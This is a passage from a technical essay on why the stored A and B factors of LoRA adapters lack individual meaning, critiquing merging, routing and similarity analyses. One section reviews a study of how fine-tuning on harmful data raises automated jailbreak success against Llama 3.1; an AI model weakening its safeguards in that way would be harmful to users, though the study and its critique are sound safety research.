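A second experiment comes closer to giving a single unit a meaning of its own. It started from a frozen adapter trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and added one trainable unit for each of two new tasks, in separate runs. Because everything else stayed fixed, the added term baᵀ equals the difference between the new update and the old one, and no change of basis can alter that difference. The two resulting adapters scored 86.7 on average. Averaging the two added units reduced this to 55.5, while keeping both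 reduced it only to 81.3.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the large drop to conflicting knowledge. But the average of the two units contributes

¼(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ,

which keeps a quarter of each task's term and adds two cross terms, b₁a₂ᵀ and b₂a₁ᵀ, that neither adapter had learned. The score could fall for that reason alone, even if the two tasks did not conflict.

LoRA-LEGO merged seven Llama-2-7B adapters with an average score of 62.2 over the seven training tasks and two new ones. Plain averaging of the factors scored 47.2, and TIES-merging, which removes small entries and resolves disagreements in sign, scored 58.3. Both baselines also work on the stored factors, so LoRA-LEGO's higher score is weak evidence that the units are meaningful.

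The most useful baseline here is the ensemble, which runs all seven adapters and averages their outputs, so its result is the same for every R. It scored 56.8. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the gap was much smaller, with LoRA-LEGO at 70.3 and the ensemble at 69.4. The two methods also scale the update differently, since the ensemble divides the summed outputs by seven and LoRA-LEGO uses its own rescaling. Zhao and colleagues found that lengthening the cluster means raised the score by 5% when the merged adapter had the same rank as a single one, so some of LoRA-LEGO's advantage over the ensemble may come from the strength of the merged update.

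They also used clustering to shrink single adapters. Keeping half of the parameters preserved 92% of the original performance, and keeping a third preserved 79%. This also does not require the units to be meaningful, because an update whose strength is concentrated in a few singular directions will tolerate a reduction in rank whatever basis its factors are in. The k strongest terms of the SVD give the rank-k matrix closest to the update, and this matrix does not depend on the factorization when the k-th strength exceeds the next one.

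### HiLoRA and the activations of single units

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiLoRA*, use the same row–column pairs for routing, or choosing which adapters or parts of adapters to switch on for a given input. They call each pair a rank-one component and describe it as the fundamental semantic unit of LoRA. Their method has two stages, and only the second uses the factors.

The first stage of HiLoRA compares the whole input with 20 examples from each adapter's training data. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and HiLoRA fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each adapter's examples. It then selects adapters whose distributions assign a high likelihood to the new input's embedding. This stage doesn't use A or B, so the choice of R can't affect it.

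The second stage looks at each token in turn. Within every selected adapter, it computes the bottleneck activations aᵢ·x, keeps the units with the largest values and ignores the rest. The overall budget is 40% of the units in the selected adapters. (In their critique of this method, Mandica and colleagues write that it scores columns of B. The formula that Han and colleagues give uses rows of A, though the critique applies equally well to either.)

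The ranking uses signed activations, so −5 ranks below 0, even though a unit with activation 0 contributes nothing. The next table applies the rule to the running example with the input (1, 2, 0) and a budget of one unit. Without routing, all five factor pairs output (4, 5, 0).

| Factors | Activations of units 1 and 2 | Unit kept | Output after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | 2 | (2, 4, 0) |
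| Sign of unit 2 flipped | 1, −2 | 1 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Row 2 of A ten times shorter, column 2 of B ten times longer | 1, 0.2 | 1 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Shear | −1, 2 | 2 | (6, 6, 0) |
| Rotation by 45° | 2.12, 0.71 | 1 | (4.5, 4.5, 0) |

These five descriptions all defined the same model before routing, but with routing they produce four different outputs. Of the changes in the first section's table, only reordering the units would always leave the output unchanged, except when there are ties.

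Han and colleagues justify routing by unit with plots of five adapters trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The plots use principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The rows of A looked random, while the columns of B formed clusters, often several within one adapter. They interpret each cluster as a different semantic aspect of the adapter.

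A change of basis can create or remove such clusters. In the running example, the rotation reduces the cosine between the two columns of B from 0.8 to 0. The number of clusters within an adapter is therefore not evidence of how many skills it has. The plots also show columns from different adapters in different places, which could reflect a real difference between their column spaces. Computing the principal angles between those spaces would show whether they differ.

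The benchmark results make it possible to separate the two stages. The table gives average scores on ten language inference tasks, five of which had their own adapter in the pool. FLAN-T5-large is a smaller language model that had already been trained on many tasks of this type. LoraRetriever is an earlier method that selects whole adapters by embedding similarity.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | FLAN-T5-large |
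|---|---|---|
| HiLoRA, both stages | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| First stage only | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Second stage only | 55.8 | 66.5 |
| LoraRetriever | 57.0 | 66.8 |

On LLaMA2-7B, the first stage alone accounts for 4.9 of the 6.4 points by which HiLoRA beats LoraRetriever. On FLAN-T5-large, the second stage matters more, and the first stage alone does worse than LoraRetriever. In a harder test on LLaMA2-7B, Han and colleagues removed every adapter trained on the same family of tasks as the test questions. Adding the second stage then helped in seven of ten families and hurt in three.

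Han and colleagues' mathematical guarantees cover only the selection of adapters in the first stage, and they acknowledge that the second stage has only experimental support. The scores suggest that choosing units by their activations often helps with these files. But they cannot show that the chosen units are the fundamental parts of an adapter, because an equivalent file would have contained different units.

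Invariance also doesn't guarantee good routing. Arrow, another method in the comparison, selects adapters using the strongest input direction of BA, which doesn't depend on the factorization. It averaged only 53.9 on LLaMA2-7B, slightly below HiLoRA's second stage alone.

### Measuring A and B separately in a study of weakened safeguards

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of fine-tuning data affects a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets. One contained general instructions, three covered law, cybersecurity and engineering, and two contained harmful requests with compliant answers.

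To find out where the model changed, they computed ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ for each layer and averaged them over the checkpoints saved during training. Layers 17, 24 and 31 stood out, particularly for the harmful datasets. They took this as a sign that these layers shift more in harmful fine-tuning.

Each adapted matrix has its own R, so rescaling the factors by a different amount in each layer could put the layers in any order by ‖A‖ or by ‖B‖ without changing the model.

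Looking for layers where both norms are large only partly solves the problem. The product ‖A‖‖B‖ stays the same when R is a multiple of the identity, but other choices of R can change it. In the running example, it is 4.47 with the original factors and 8.31 after the shear, while ‖BA‖ is 3.16 in both cases. The smallest product possible under any R is the sum of the update's singular values, here 4. Since ‖BA‖ is never larger than ‖A‖‖B‖, the update must be small if both norms are small, but it can also be small when both are large.

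The norm of B may still have been a reasonable guide in this study. B normally starts at zero, and if A stays close to a random starting point, A's rows remain nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so ‖BA‖ is roughly proportional to ‖B‖. This reasoning does not apply to the norm of A, which is already well above zero at the start of training, when the update is zero. Pandey and colleagues averaged the norm of A itself, not the norm of its change since the start.

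They also plotted the adapter weights from many checkpoints with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Checkpoints from the same training run lay along a smooth path, and the paths differed between datasets. They interpret this to mean that the weights change in a structured way specific to each domain.

Smooth paths are expected, because training moves the factors in small steps. The separation between paths is harder to interpret, because applying the same R to every checkpoint of one run could move its whole path far from the others without changing any of its models. Two runs on the same data with different random starting values could also end up on separate paths, so the separation can't count as evidence about the datasets without such a pair of runs as a control.

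Most of the paper does not depend on reading single rows and columns, because its other measurements stay the same when an adapter's basis changes. Pandey and colleagues measured vulnerability by attacking the models with three automated jailbreak methods and classifying the responses. The attacks' average success rate was 18.8% for the original model, 20.4% after training on general instructions, 21.7% after training on law or cybersecurity data, and 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful datasets. The researchers also measured how far the model's internal activations moved between checkpoints, and estimated how much of each dataset feature's effect on vulnerability passed through this movement.

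Their main conclusion, that features of the training data such as toxicity are linked to vulnerability, is therefore as well supported as before. That support is limited, since they used only six datasets and the increases for law and cybersecurity were under three points. But the claim about layers 17, 24 and 31 loses its support, so a developer who relied on it could protect the wrong layers.

### How far the objection goes

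Mandica and colleagues state the general objection in an appendix to their paper on GPart, a fine-tuning method that has no A and B. They direct it at LoRA-LEGO and HiLoRA. They argue that allowing only for permutations ignores the continuous freedom in choosing R, and that scores for individual rows or columns depend on an arbitrary scale produced by the optimizer. Two adapters trained from different random seeds will usually have different factors even if their updates are the same, so these methods would treat them as dissimilar.

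Mandica and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with allowing for signed permutations, which include sign flips. But Zhao and colleagues prove their property only for reordering, not sign flips, so the gap is somewhat wider than the objection suggests. To address this, Mandica and colleagues recommend working from the SVD of the update.

Because the algebra allows any R, a stored unit cannot be read as a fact about the model. The methods may still perform well, since training does not produce a random R. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapters in their main experiments with the same rank and settings. If adapters also start from the same A and stay close to it, row 3 of A in one adapter will resemble row 3 of A in another, and comparing or averaging the two rows can be sensible.

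*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* covers the extreme case. Some versions of LoRA freeze A and share it between adapters, and a weighted average of the B matrices is then exact:

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)A = w₁B₁A + w₂B₂A.

The best defence of methods that use the stored factors is that the adapters share A, which also explains how these methods can score well without the units having any meaning. Replacing the shared A with R⁻¹A, and B₁ and B₂ with B₁R and B₂R, changes all the units but keeps the average exact and every benchmark score the same. The scores are evidence that the adapters share a basis, but not that this basis is better than any other.

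Adapters can even merge perfectly when their units disagree. In the running example, averaging the original factors with the sheared ones gives

```
B = | 2  2    |     A = | 1  -0.5  0 |     BA = | 2  1  0 |
    | 1  2.5  |         | 0   1    0 |          | 1  2  0 |
    | 0  0    |                                 | 0  0  0 |
```

This is exactly the original update. The merge works because unit 1 has the same column in both versions and unit 2 has the same row. But the versions differ in what unit 1 detects and what unit 2 writes.

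It is unclear how much the published results depend on the adapters sharing a training recipe. Zhao and colleagues retrained three of their seven adapters at rank 16 and merged them with others of rank 8. LoRA-LEGO then beat the ensemble by only 0.5 points, compared with 5.4 in the main Llama-2-7B experiment. We would expect this if the method needs adapters with matching recipes. But the retrained adapters were also better at their tasks, which raised the ensemble's score, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

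*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) is motivated by the concern that adapters trained on different tasks may have incompatible bases. It requires the rows of A to be perpendicular and of length one, so R can only be a rotation or reflection, and then aligns the adapters by choosing among these. This makes adapters easier to compare, but a rotation still mixes the rows, so the constraint does not give any individual row a meaning.

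A direct test would apply a separate random R to every adapter before running LoRA-LEGO or HiLoRA. Whether the scores fell or stayed the same, the result would not show that the stored units are meaningful. A fall would show that the method relies on the particular bases in the files, while unchanged scores would show that quite different units work equally well, much as different sets of pruned units gave nearly the same accuracy in Kim's audit.

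### Which conclusions can be repaired

No further measurement of the same adapter file can support a claim about the individual stored rows and columns themselves. Other claims are about the update, and measuring the factors was just a poor way to test them. Those claims may be true, and they can be checked from the adapter files.

| Claim | Status | Appropriate check |
|---|---|---|
| Each row–column pair is a semantic unit | Void | None, since equivalent files contain different pairs |
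| The clusters of columns within one adapter are separate skills | Void | None, for the same reason |
| Adapters for different tasks write to different directions | Open | Principal angles between their column spaces |
| Layers 17, 24 and 31 change most in harmful fine-tuning | Open | ‖BA‖ in each layer |
| Training on different domains moves the model along different paths | Open | Distances between updates, with repeated runs on the same data |
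| LoRA-LEGO outperforms the baselines | Stands for the files tested | A separate random R for each adapter |
| Embeddings of the input can select useful adapters | Stands | Not needed, since the method doesn't use the factors |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data makes jailbreaks more successful | Stands | Not needed, since the evidence is the model's responses |

The check for the layers takes little computation. Setting both adapters equal in the inner-product formula of the previous section gives ‖BA‖² = tr[(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)], which needs only two 16 × 16 matrices for each adapted weight matrix in this study. If a layer contains several adapted matrices, the squared norms of their updates can be added, after including the scale α/r wherever it differs. ‖BA‖ is zero at the start of training, so using it also removes the contribution of A's random starting values. Adapted matrices can differ in size,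 so dividing ‖BA‖ by the norm of the frozen matrix would show which ones changed most relative to their original weights.

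## Why trained factors show patterns, and what the patterns record

The algebra allows any R, but nobody applies a random R to a trained adapter. Training produced one particular pair of factors by a definite procedure, so the rows of that pair might be special for reasons the algebra doesn't cover.

Training restricts the factors much more than the algebra does, and trained factors show regular patterns. But many of these patterns come from the random initialization or the optimizer, and would look the same whatever the adapter had learned.

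### What gradient descent keeps constant

The simplest case is gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. By the chain rule, the gradients for the factors are BᵀG and GAᵀ, so

dA/dt = −BᵀG and dB/dt = −GAᵀ.

The r × r matrix AAᵀ contains the inner products between the rows of A, and BᵀB contains those between the columns of B. The product rule gives

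d(AAᵀ)/dt = −BᵀGAᵀ − AGᵀB
d(BᵀB)/dt = −AGᵀB − BᵀGAᵀ.

The two right-hand sides are equal, so AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant throughout training, whatever the loss. Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026) note in *Balanced LoRA* that this conservation law was already known from work on linear networks.

With the usual start, B is zero and the random rows of A are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, because the inputs greatly outnumber the rows, as *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* points out. With 4,096 inputs, the cosine between two random rows is typically about 0.016. Suppose for now that the rows are exactly perpendicular and all have length c. Then AAᵀ − BᵀB starts at c²I, where I is the identity matrix, and it stays there, so

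AAᵀ = c²I + BᵀB.

Adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change a matrix's eigenvectors. AAᵀ and BᵀB therefore share eigenvectors q₁, …, qᵣ, and the SVDs of the two factors are

B = β₁u₁q₁ᵀ + … + βᵣuᵣqᵣᵀ
A = α₁q₁v₁ᵀ + … + αᵣqᵣvᵣᵀ, with αᵢ² = c² + βᵢ².

When we multiply B by A, the cross terms vanish because the q's are perpendicular, and what remains is

BA = α₁β₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + αᵣβᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

This is the SVD of the update. The right singular vectors of A are therefore the right singular vectors of ΔW, and they come in the same order, since αᵢβᵢ grows with βᵢ. The strongest input direction of A must then also be the update's strongest, whereas in the sheared example of the second section it was close to the update's weakest.

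The individual rows are another matter. Row k of A is a mixture of all the vᵢ, with weights that depend on entry k of each qᵢ, and nothing lines the q's up with the coordinate axes. Here are two factor pairs for the update of the running example, both with c = 1:

```
B = | 1.13  0.56 |     A = | 1.33  1.33  0 |
    | 1.13 -0.56 |         | 0.90 -0.90  0 |
    | 0     0    |

B = | 1.19  0.40 |     A = | 1.58  0.30  0 |
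    | 0.40  1.19 |         | 0.30  1.58  0 |
    | 0     0    |
```

Up to rounding, both pairs give the same update and satisfy AAᵀ − BᵀB = I, but the rows of A lie along singular directions only in the first pair. For the example's original factors, every entry of AAᵀ − BᵀB is −4, so gradient flow from this kind of start could never produce them.

So the objection has some merit. Once c and the update are given, the factors are fixed up to a rotation or reflection. At rank 8, this leaves 28 degrees of freedom instead of 64.

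The starting value of A determines which rotation the file contains. *RefLoRA* (Zhang, Li and Giannakis, 2025) proves that a gradient descent step from rotated factors makes exactly the same change to the weights as a step from the original ones. If we rotate the starting A, every later A and B rotates with it, and the update is the same at each step. With normally distributed starting numbers, the rotated start is exactly as probable as the original, so a run with the same data was equally likely to end at any rotation of the stored pair. Under plain gradient descent, the direction of row 3 within the row space therefore reflects the random starting numbers and gives no information about the data.

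### Small departures, and one large one

In practice, the rows of the starting matrix A₀ are only nearly perpendicular, so the exact relation under gradient flow is AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB. At rank 64 with 12,288 inputs, the width of GPT-3, the eigenvalues of A₀A₀ᵀ range by chance from about 0.86c² to 1.15c². While B is small, these differences determine which singular vector of A comes first. A strength βᵢ must reach roughly half of c before it clearly outweighs them. After light fine-tuning, the leading singular vectors of A may therefore come mostly from the seed, the number that sets the random starting values.

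Finite steps add a small error. One step of size η changes AAᵀ − BᵀB by

η²(BᵀGGᵀB − AGᵀGAᵀ).

Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total drift, so plain gradient descent with a small learning rate stays close to the ideal.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the trained numbers slightly at each step, also stops AAᵀ − BᵀB from staying constant. Under gradient flow with decay rate λ, this difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). But if it started as a multiple of the identity, it remains one, so with weight decay alone the singular vectors of A still match those of ΔW.

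LoRA is usually trained with Adam, often in a version called AdamW that handles weight decay separately. Adam divides each entry's averaged gradient by an estimate of that entry's typical gradient size. Because this rescales the entries of BᵀG and GAᵀ separately, the two right-hand sides above no longer match.

The argument about rotations also fails with Adam. Suppose the gradient for two entries in one column of A is (2, 1). Adam's first step moves both entries equally, in proportion to (1, 1). Now rotate the two rows by 45°, which turns the gradient into (0.71, 2.12). Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1), but rotating back turns this into (1.41, 0), so the same data now move only the first entry. Reordering the units or flipping their signs still doesn't affect how the model trains, so their numbering and signs remain arbitrary.

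Adam can therefore make the stored axes special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a similar effect in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. The architecture gives little reason for any coordinate of this vector to stand out, yet in trained models a few coordinates take unusually large values. After testing several explanations, they concluded that Adam was the likely cause.

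This is probably the best argument for looking at the raw basis of an adapter. Even so, it is an argument that the axes differ statistically from random directions, which is much weaker than saying that each axis stands for something. An optimizer that treats entries separately would favour the stored axes whatever the task. To show that unit 3 detects, say, legal language, one would need evidence that the preference follows the data. (Some training methods add a prior that selects a basis on purpose, and a later section covers them.)

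### Balanced factors can still rotate

Weight decay also prefers some equivalent pairs to others, because it penalizes ‖A‖² + ‖B‖². Replacing the factors with BR and R⁻¹A turns this sum into

tr(AAᵀS⁻¹) + tr(BᵀBS), with S = RRᵀ.

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero shows that the sum is smallest when the new factors satisfy AAᵀ = BᵀB. Such a pair is called balanced. The minimum is twice the sum of the update's singular values. Replacing R with RQ, where Q is a rotation, doesn't change S, so every rotation of a balanced pair is also balanced.

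| Factors of the running example | ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² | Condition number | First row of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 | (1, 0, 0) |
| After the shear | 26 | 66 | (1, −1, 0) |
| Balanced, along the singular directions | 8 | 6 | (1.22, 1.22, 0) |
| Balanced, then rotated by 45° | 8 | 6 | (1.37, 0.37, 0) |

The condition number here is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest at the minimum, leaving out the flat directions. The larger it is, the more slowly gradient descent closes the last part of the gap. Castin and colleagues derive it for a simple problem, fitting BA to a target matrix of rank r:

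(α₁² + β₁²) / min(αᵣ², βᵣ²),

where α₁ and αᵣ are the largest and smallest singular values of A, and β₁ and βᵣ those of B. They prove that balanced pairs give the lowest possible value.

In the first section's example with single numbers, the result of a gradient step depended on the factorization. In general, one step from the pair (BR, R⁻¹A) changes the update by

−η(BSBᵀG + GAᵀS⁻¹A) + η²GAᵀBᵀG.

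Zhang and colleagues use this formula, in different notation, to show that the choice of factors affects the step only through S, so stretching the factors changes the step but rotating them does not. Their method, RefLoRA, chooses S at every step to balance the factors, which makes all equivalent pairs produce the same step. At rank 32 on LLaMA2-7B, it averaged 80.8% on eight commonsense reasoning datasets, compared with 77.6% for ordinary LoRA. Adam records squared gradients for each matrix entry, and this record cannot be converted to a new basis, so with Adam, RefLoRA switches back to the original axes after each step.

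Castin and colleagues instead replace the factors with their balanced SVD form after every step, which fixes the rotation as well. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-3B on mathematics problems at rank 128 and reached a loss of 1.014, against 1.030 for LoRA and 1.032 for RefLoRA. At rank 8, the two balanced methods reached nearly equal losses of 1.026 and 1.027, against 1.035 for LoRA. The methods differ in more than their choice of rotation, so we can't attribute the gap at rank 128 to the rotation alone.

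Balance is of limited help in reading adapter files, because it guarantees that the singular vectors of A are those of the update but leaves the rows of A arbitrary unless something else fixes the rotation.

### The subspace comparison in the original LoRA paper

The paper that introduced LoRA contains a well-known analysis of this kind. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether a high rank lets an adapter learn more useful directions. They trained GPT-3 adapters of rank 8 and rank 64, took the right singular vectors of each A, and measured how much of the space spanned by the top i vectors of one lay in the space spanned by the top j vectors of the other:

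φ(i, j) = ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ′‖² / min(i, j).

Here the columns of Uᵢ are the top i singular vectors of the rank-8 matrix, and the columns of Uⱼ′ are the top j singular vectors of the rank-64 matrix. This is the average squared cosine from the second section, applied to these vectors.

In the 48th of the model's 96 layers, the top directions overlapped with a similarity above 0.5, while the others overlapped little. Other layers showed a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues concluded that the top directions are the most useful and that the rest may contain mostly random noise accumulated during training.

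Only φ(8, 64), which compares the two complete row spaces, is invariant. The other values of φ are computed from only the top singular vectors of A, and rescaling or shearing the factors can put any direction of the row space first.

Part of the conclusion still holds. If two unit vectors, one in each row space, have a squared cosine above 0.5, the smallest principal angle between the spaces is less than 45°, however the vectors were found. The adapters therefore share an input direction, at least approximately. Chance can't explain this, since two random directions among 12,288 inputs have an average squared cosine of 0.00008. In general, φ(i, j) times min(i, j) can't exceed the sum of the squared cosines of all the principal angles, so a high φ(i, j) is sound evidence of overlap, though a low value for the leading vectors doesn't rule it out.

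Calling the shared direction the strongest one in the update is a fair approximation if three further conditions hold: A started with nearly perpendicular rows, B grew large enough to outweigh the chance differences among them, and the optimizer did not disturb the relation much. The first condition holds for a random start at this width. The third is uncertain because Hu and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, though the decay itself would have had little effect. On MNLI, one of their language inference tasks, their settings imply about 6,100 steps with a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.0002, so the decay would have shrunk A by only about 6%.

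Their second experiment is relevant to the middle condition. They trained two rank-64 adapters from different seeds and again found shared leading directions, more for the query matrices than for the value matrices (two of the weight matrices in each attention layer). Two matrices of random numbers shared none. If the leading singular vectors of A had come from its starting values, the two adapters would have shared none either. At least some of the leading vectors must therefore reflect training.

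The lower directions are harder to interpret. A starts with strength c in all r directions, and where B stays near zero, A keeps that strength even though those directions barely affect the update. Directions that differ between runs may therefore be left over from the starting values rather than noise accumulated during training. The singular values of ΔW would show how much each direction matters.

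Other evidence in the paper supports the conclusion that a low rank is enough. With adapters on the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% and rank 64 scored 73.5% on WikiSQL, which tests translating questions into database queries. On MNLI, the scores were 91.3% and 91.4%. When Hu and colleagues compare the update with the frozen weights, they use the singular vectors of ΔW itself, so that comparison is invariant.

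### Why A matrices look alike across tasks

The seed has also led people to make a more consequential mistake, inferring that A holds knowledge common to all tasks and B holds what is specific to each. The inference seemed natural because several research groups had trained adapters on different tasks and found that the A matrices were nearly the same while the B matrices differed.

In *HydraLoRA*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained separate LLaMA2-7B adapters for summarization, answering questions about a given text, and extracting information, all with data from the instruction dataset Dolly-15K. When they plotted the adapter matrices with t-SNE, the points for A from different tasks overlapped, while those for B were easy to tell apart. They called this difference an artifact of how the matrices are initialized, but described A as tending to capture what the domains have in common.

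They then designed an adapter with one shared A and several B matrices, and trained a router to weight the B matrices for each input. At rank 8, it scored 47.2 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 46.6 for an ordinary rank-32 adapter with twice as many parameters.

The FedSA-LoRA method applied the same idea to federated fine-tuning, in which several clients train on private data and a server combines their parameters. Its clients send only their A matrices to the server. In *HydraOpt*, Ceritli, Bohdal and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct adapters for five English tasks, including grammar correction and summarization. They too suggested that A captures what the domains have in common, but added that the behaviour may stem from the initialization.

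The caption of the HydraLoRA plot gives a single random seed, 42. If every adapter starts from the same A and training hardly changes it, the A matrices will end up alike regardless of what the tasks have in common.

Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested this by changing the seed. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query matrices of LLaMA2-7B, using the classification and summarization examples from Dolly-15K. At each layer, they compared the A matrices' row spaces with each other and the B matrices' column spaces with each other, using the average squared cosine of the principal angles.

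| Comparison | Similarity of A | Similarity of B |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, same seed | High | Lower than A |
| Same task, different seeds | Little | Higher than A |
| Different tasks, different seeds | Little | Higher than A |

The second row of the table shows that A does not hold the knowledge a task requires. If it did, two adapters trained on the same task should have similar A matrices, and they did not. For comparison, two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional input space have an average similarity of 0.002.

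Ban and Ji also compared each adapter with its own early state. The A matrix stayed close to where it began, while B changed substantially. They repeated the experiment with two federated clients that had different kinds of tasks, and the A matrices were again similar only when they had the same initialization. They conclude that earlier studies, including FedSA-LoRA, mistook the effect of a common initialization for shared knowledge.

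Evidence for this existed before most of these methods appeared. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* compared adapters for RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model, on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The A matrices were similar across different tasks when they started from the same values, but dissimilar when they started from different values, even in five runs on the same task.

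The same paper reports results for adapters in which A stays frozen at its random starting value and only B is trained. On MMLU, a Llama-2-7B adapter of this kind with rank 64 scored 46.5, compared with 44.8 for an ordinary adapter of rank 32, which has about as many trainable parameters. An adapter can therefore do well even when A contains nothing learned from the training data.

In the GLUE experiment, the B matrices were similar only for the same task, but Ban and Ji found fairly stable similarity in B even across tasks. Their tasks came from one instruction dataset with a common prompt format, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

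### Why A moves so little and B follows the task

The gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at the first step because B is zero, and it stays small while B is small. As long as A remains near A₀, we can write B ≈ MA₀ᵀ, where M is the sum of all the gradient steps that full fine-tuning would have applied to the weight matrix under the same gradients. Suppose M consists mainly of one term σuvᵀ. Then

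B ≈ σu(A₀v)ᵀ,

so every column of B is a multiple of u, whatever the seed. This explains how the column space of B can be similar in runs with different seeds. The individual columns still depend on the seed, because their signs and lengths come from A₀v.

The update captures the input direction v less accurately. It can respond only to the part of v that lies in the row space of A₀. With rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, the cosine between v and this part is typically about 0.04, so the direction the update responds to is almost perpendicular to v. Training can correct this by moving A towards v, but A has to move a long way.

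In *IPA*, Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison by adapting the language model Flan-T5 to 27 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, starting every adapter from the same seed. They flattened each adapter's A matrices into one long vector and its B matrices into another, then compared the vectors using cosine similarity. Each A vector remained similar to its starting value, and all pairs of tasks had nearly the same A similarity. The B vectors formed groups of related tasks, and almost the same groups appeared when the researchers fully fine-tuned the model on each task and compared the weight changes.

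A cosine between flattened factors depends on the factorization, but in this experiment it was a good substitute for an invariant measurement. The inner product of two updates is tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]. If both A matrices are still close to the same A₀, then A₂A₁ᵀ is close to c²I, and the inner product of the updates is about c² times the inner product of B₁ and B₂. The cosine between the B matrices therefore approximates the cosine between the updates. With different seeds, A₂A₁ᵀ would be nearly zero and the approximation would fail, so two adapters for the same task could have B matrices with a cosine near zero.

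Yin and colleagues showed where the similarity came from without varying the seed, by comparing each A directly with its starting value. They consider the random A a weakness because it discards input information without regard to the data. Choosing A from the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs raised average accuracy on commonsense reasoning by 1.5 points.

### An invariant measurement of the wrong thing

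The mistake about shared knowledge differs from those in the previous section. Principal angles do not depend on R, so Ban and Ji, and anyone who used these angles to argue for shared knowledge, would get the same similarities from any equivalent factors. The row space is a real property of the update, but random initialization fixed most of it before training began.

An example with a frozen A makes the distinction clearer. Take A with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and train two B matrices:

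```
B₁ = | 2  1 |     B₂ = | 1 -2 |
     | 1  2 |          | 2 -1 |
     | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |
```

The two updates have the same row space, so all the principal angles between the two spaces are zero. But the inner product of the updates is 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0, so their cosine is zero. The identical row spaces show only that both adapters had the same A.

t-SNE plots and average differences between stored entries, which Tian and colleagues and Ceritli and colleagues used, have both problems. They depend on the factorization and they pick up the seed. Ceritli and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the subspaces and removes the first problem but not the second.

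Sharing A can still work, because several B matrices can use the same random projection of the input. The explanation doesn't change HydraLoRA's benchmark scores, but it does matter when deciding what to share.

Ban and Ji argue for sharing B because that is where the learning happens. They tested the models of eight federated clients on all eight clients' tasks. Sharing B gave an average ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with a reference answer) of 66.3, and sharing A gave 44.3. But the gain was only 1.3 points in their main comparison with FedSA-LoRA, so much of the 22-point gap may come from testing clients on tasks they had not trained on.

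Ban and Ji's low average similarity doesn't prove that training left no common trace in A, so they and the original LoRA paper, which found shared directions in A across seeds, can both be right. Ban and Ji average the squared cosines over all r directions. If two rank-64 adapters had one direction exactly in common and were otherwise unrelated, their average similarity would be only about 0.02. The shared direction would still show up in Hu and colleagues' comparison of the leading vectors, or in a list of the individual principal angles. The studies also used different models and tasks, so A may have moved further in GPT-3.

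To find that trace, a study should report the angles individually and compare each A with its own starting value. If nobody saved that value, the original training script and seed can usually reproduce it. Otherwise, a second run on the same data with a different seed provides the control. For public adapters of unknown history, a row-space similarity far above r/d_in across all r directions is better evidence of a shared starting matrix than of related training tasks.

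## Computing the update's singular directions from the stored factors

The singular vectors of A match those of the update ΔW only if training preserved a particular relation between the factors, which Adam does not guarantee. However, a short calculation gives the singular directions of ΔW from any pair of factors that produces it.

### The QR–SVD algorithm

The calculation relies on the thin QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix as a matrix Q of the same shape with orthonormal columns, multiplied by a small upper triangular matrix. Textbooks call the small matrix R. Here it always has a subscript, and it is unrelated to the change of basis R. The algorithm has four steps:

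1. Decompose B and the transpose of A: B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the r × r core, M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the SVD of the core, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Map the result back to full length: U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

The columns of U are the update's output directions, and the columns of V are its input directions. The strengths are the diagonal entries of Σ times the scale α/r. The scale does not affect the directions. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) uses this algorithm and credits it to a 1986 paper by Heath and colleagues.

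To prove that it works, substitute the decompositions into the product:

BA = Q_B R_B (Q_A R_A)ᵀ = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ = (Q_B Û) Σ (Q_A V̂)ᵀ = UΣVᵀ.

This is an SVD if Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries and if U and V have orthonormal columns. Step 3 ensures the first condition. The second holds for U because UᵀU = ÛᵀQ_BᵀQ_BÛ = ÛᵀÛ = I, and the same argument works for V. The proof also holds if the update has rank below r, in which case some of the strengths are zero.

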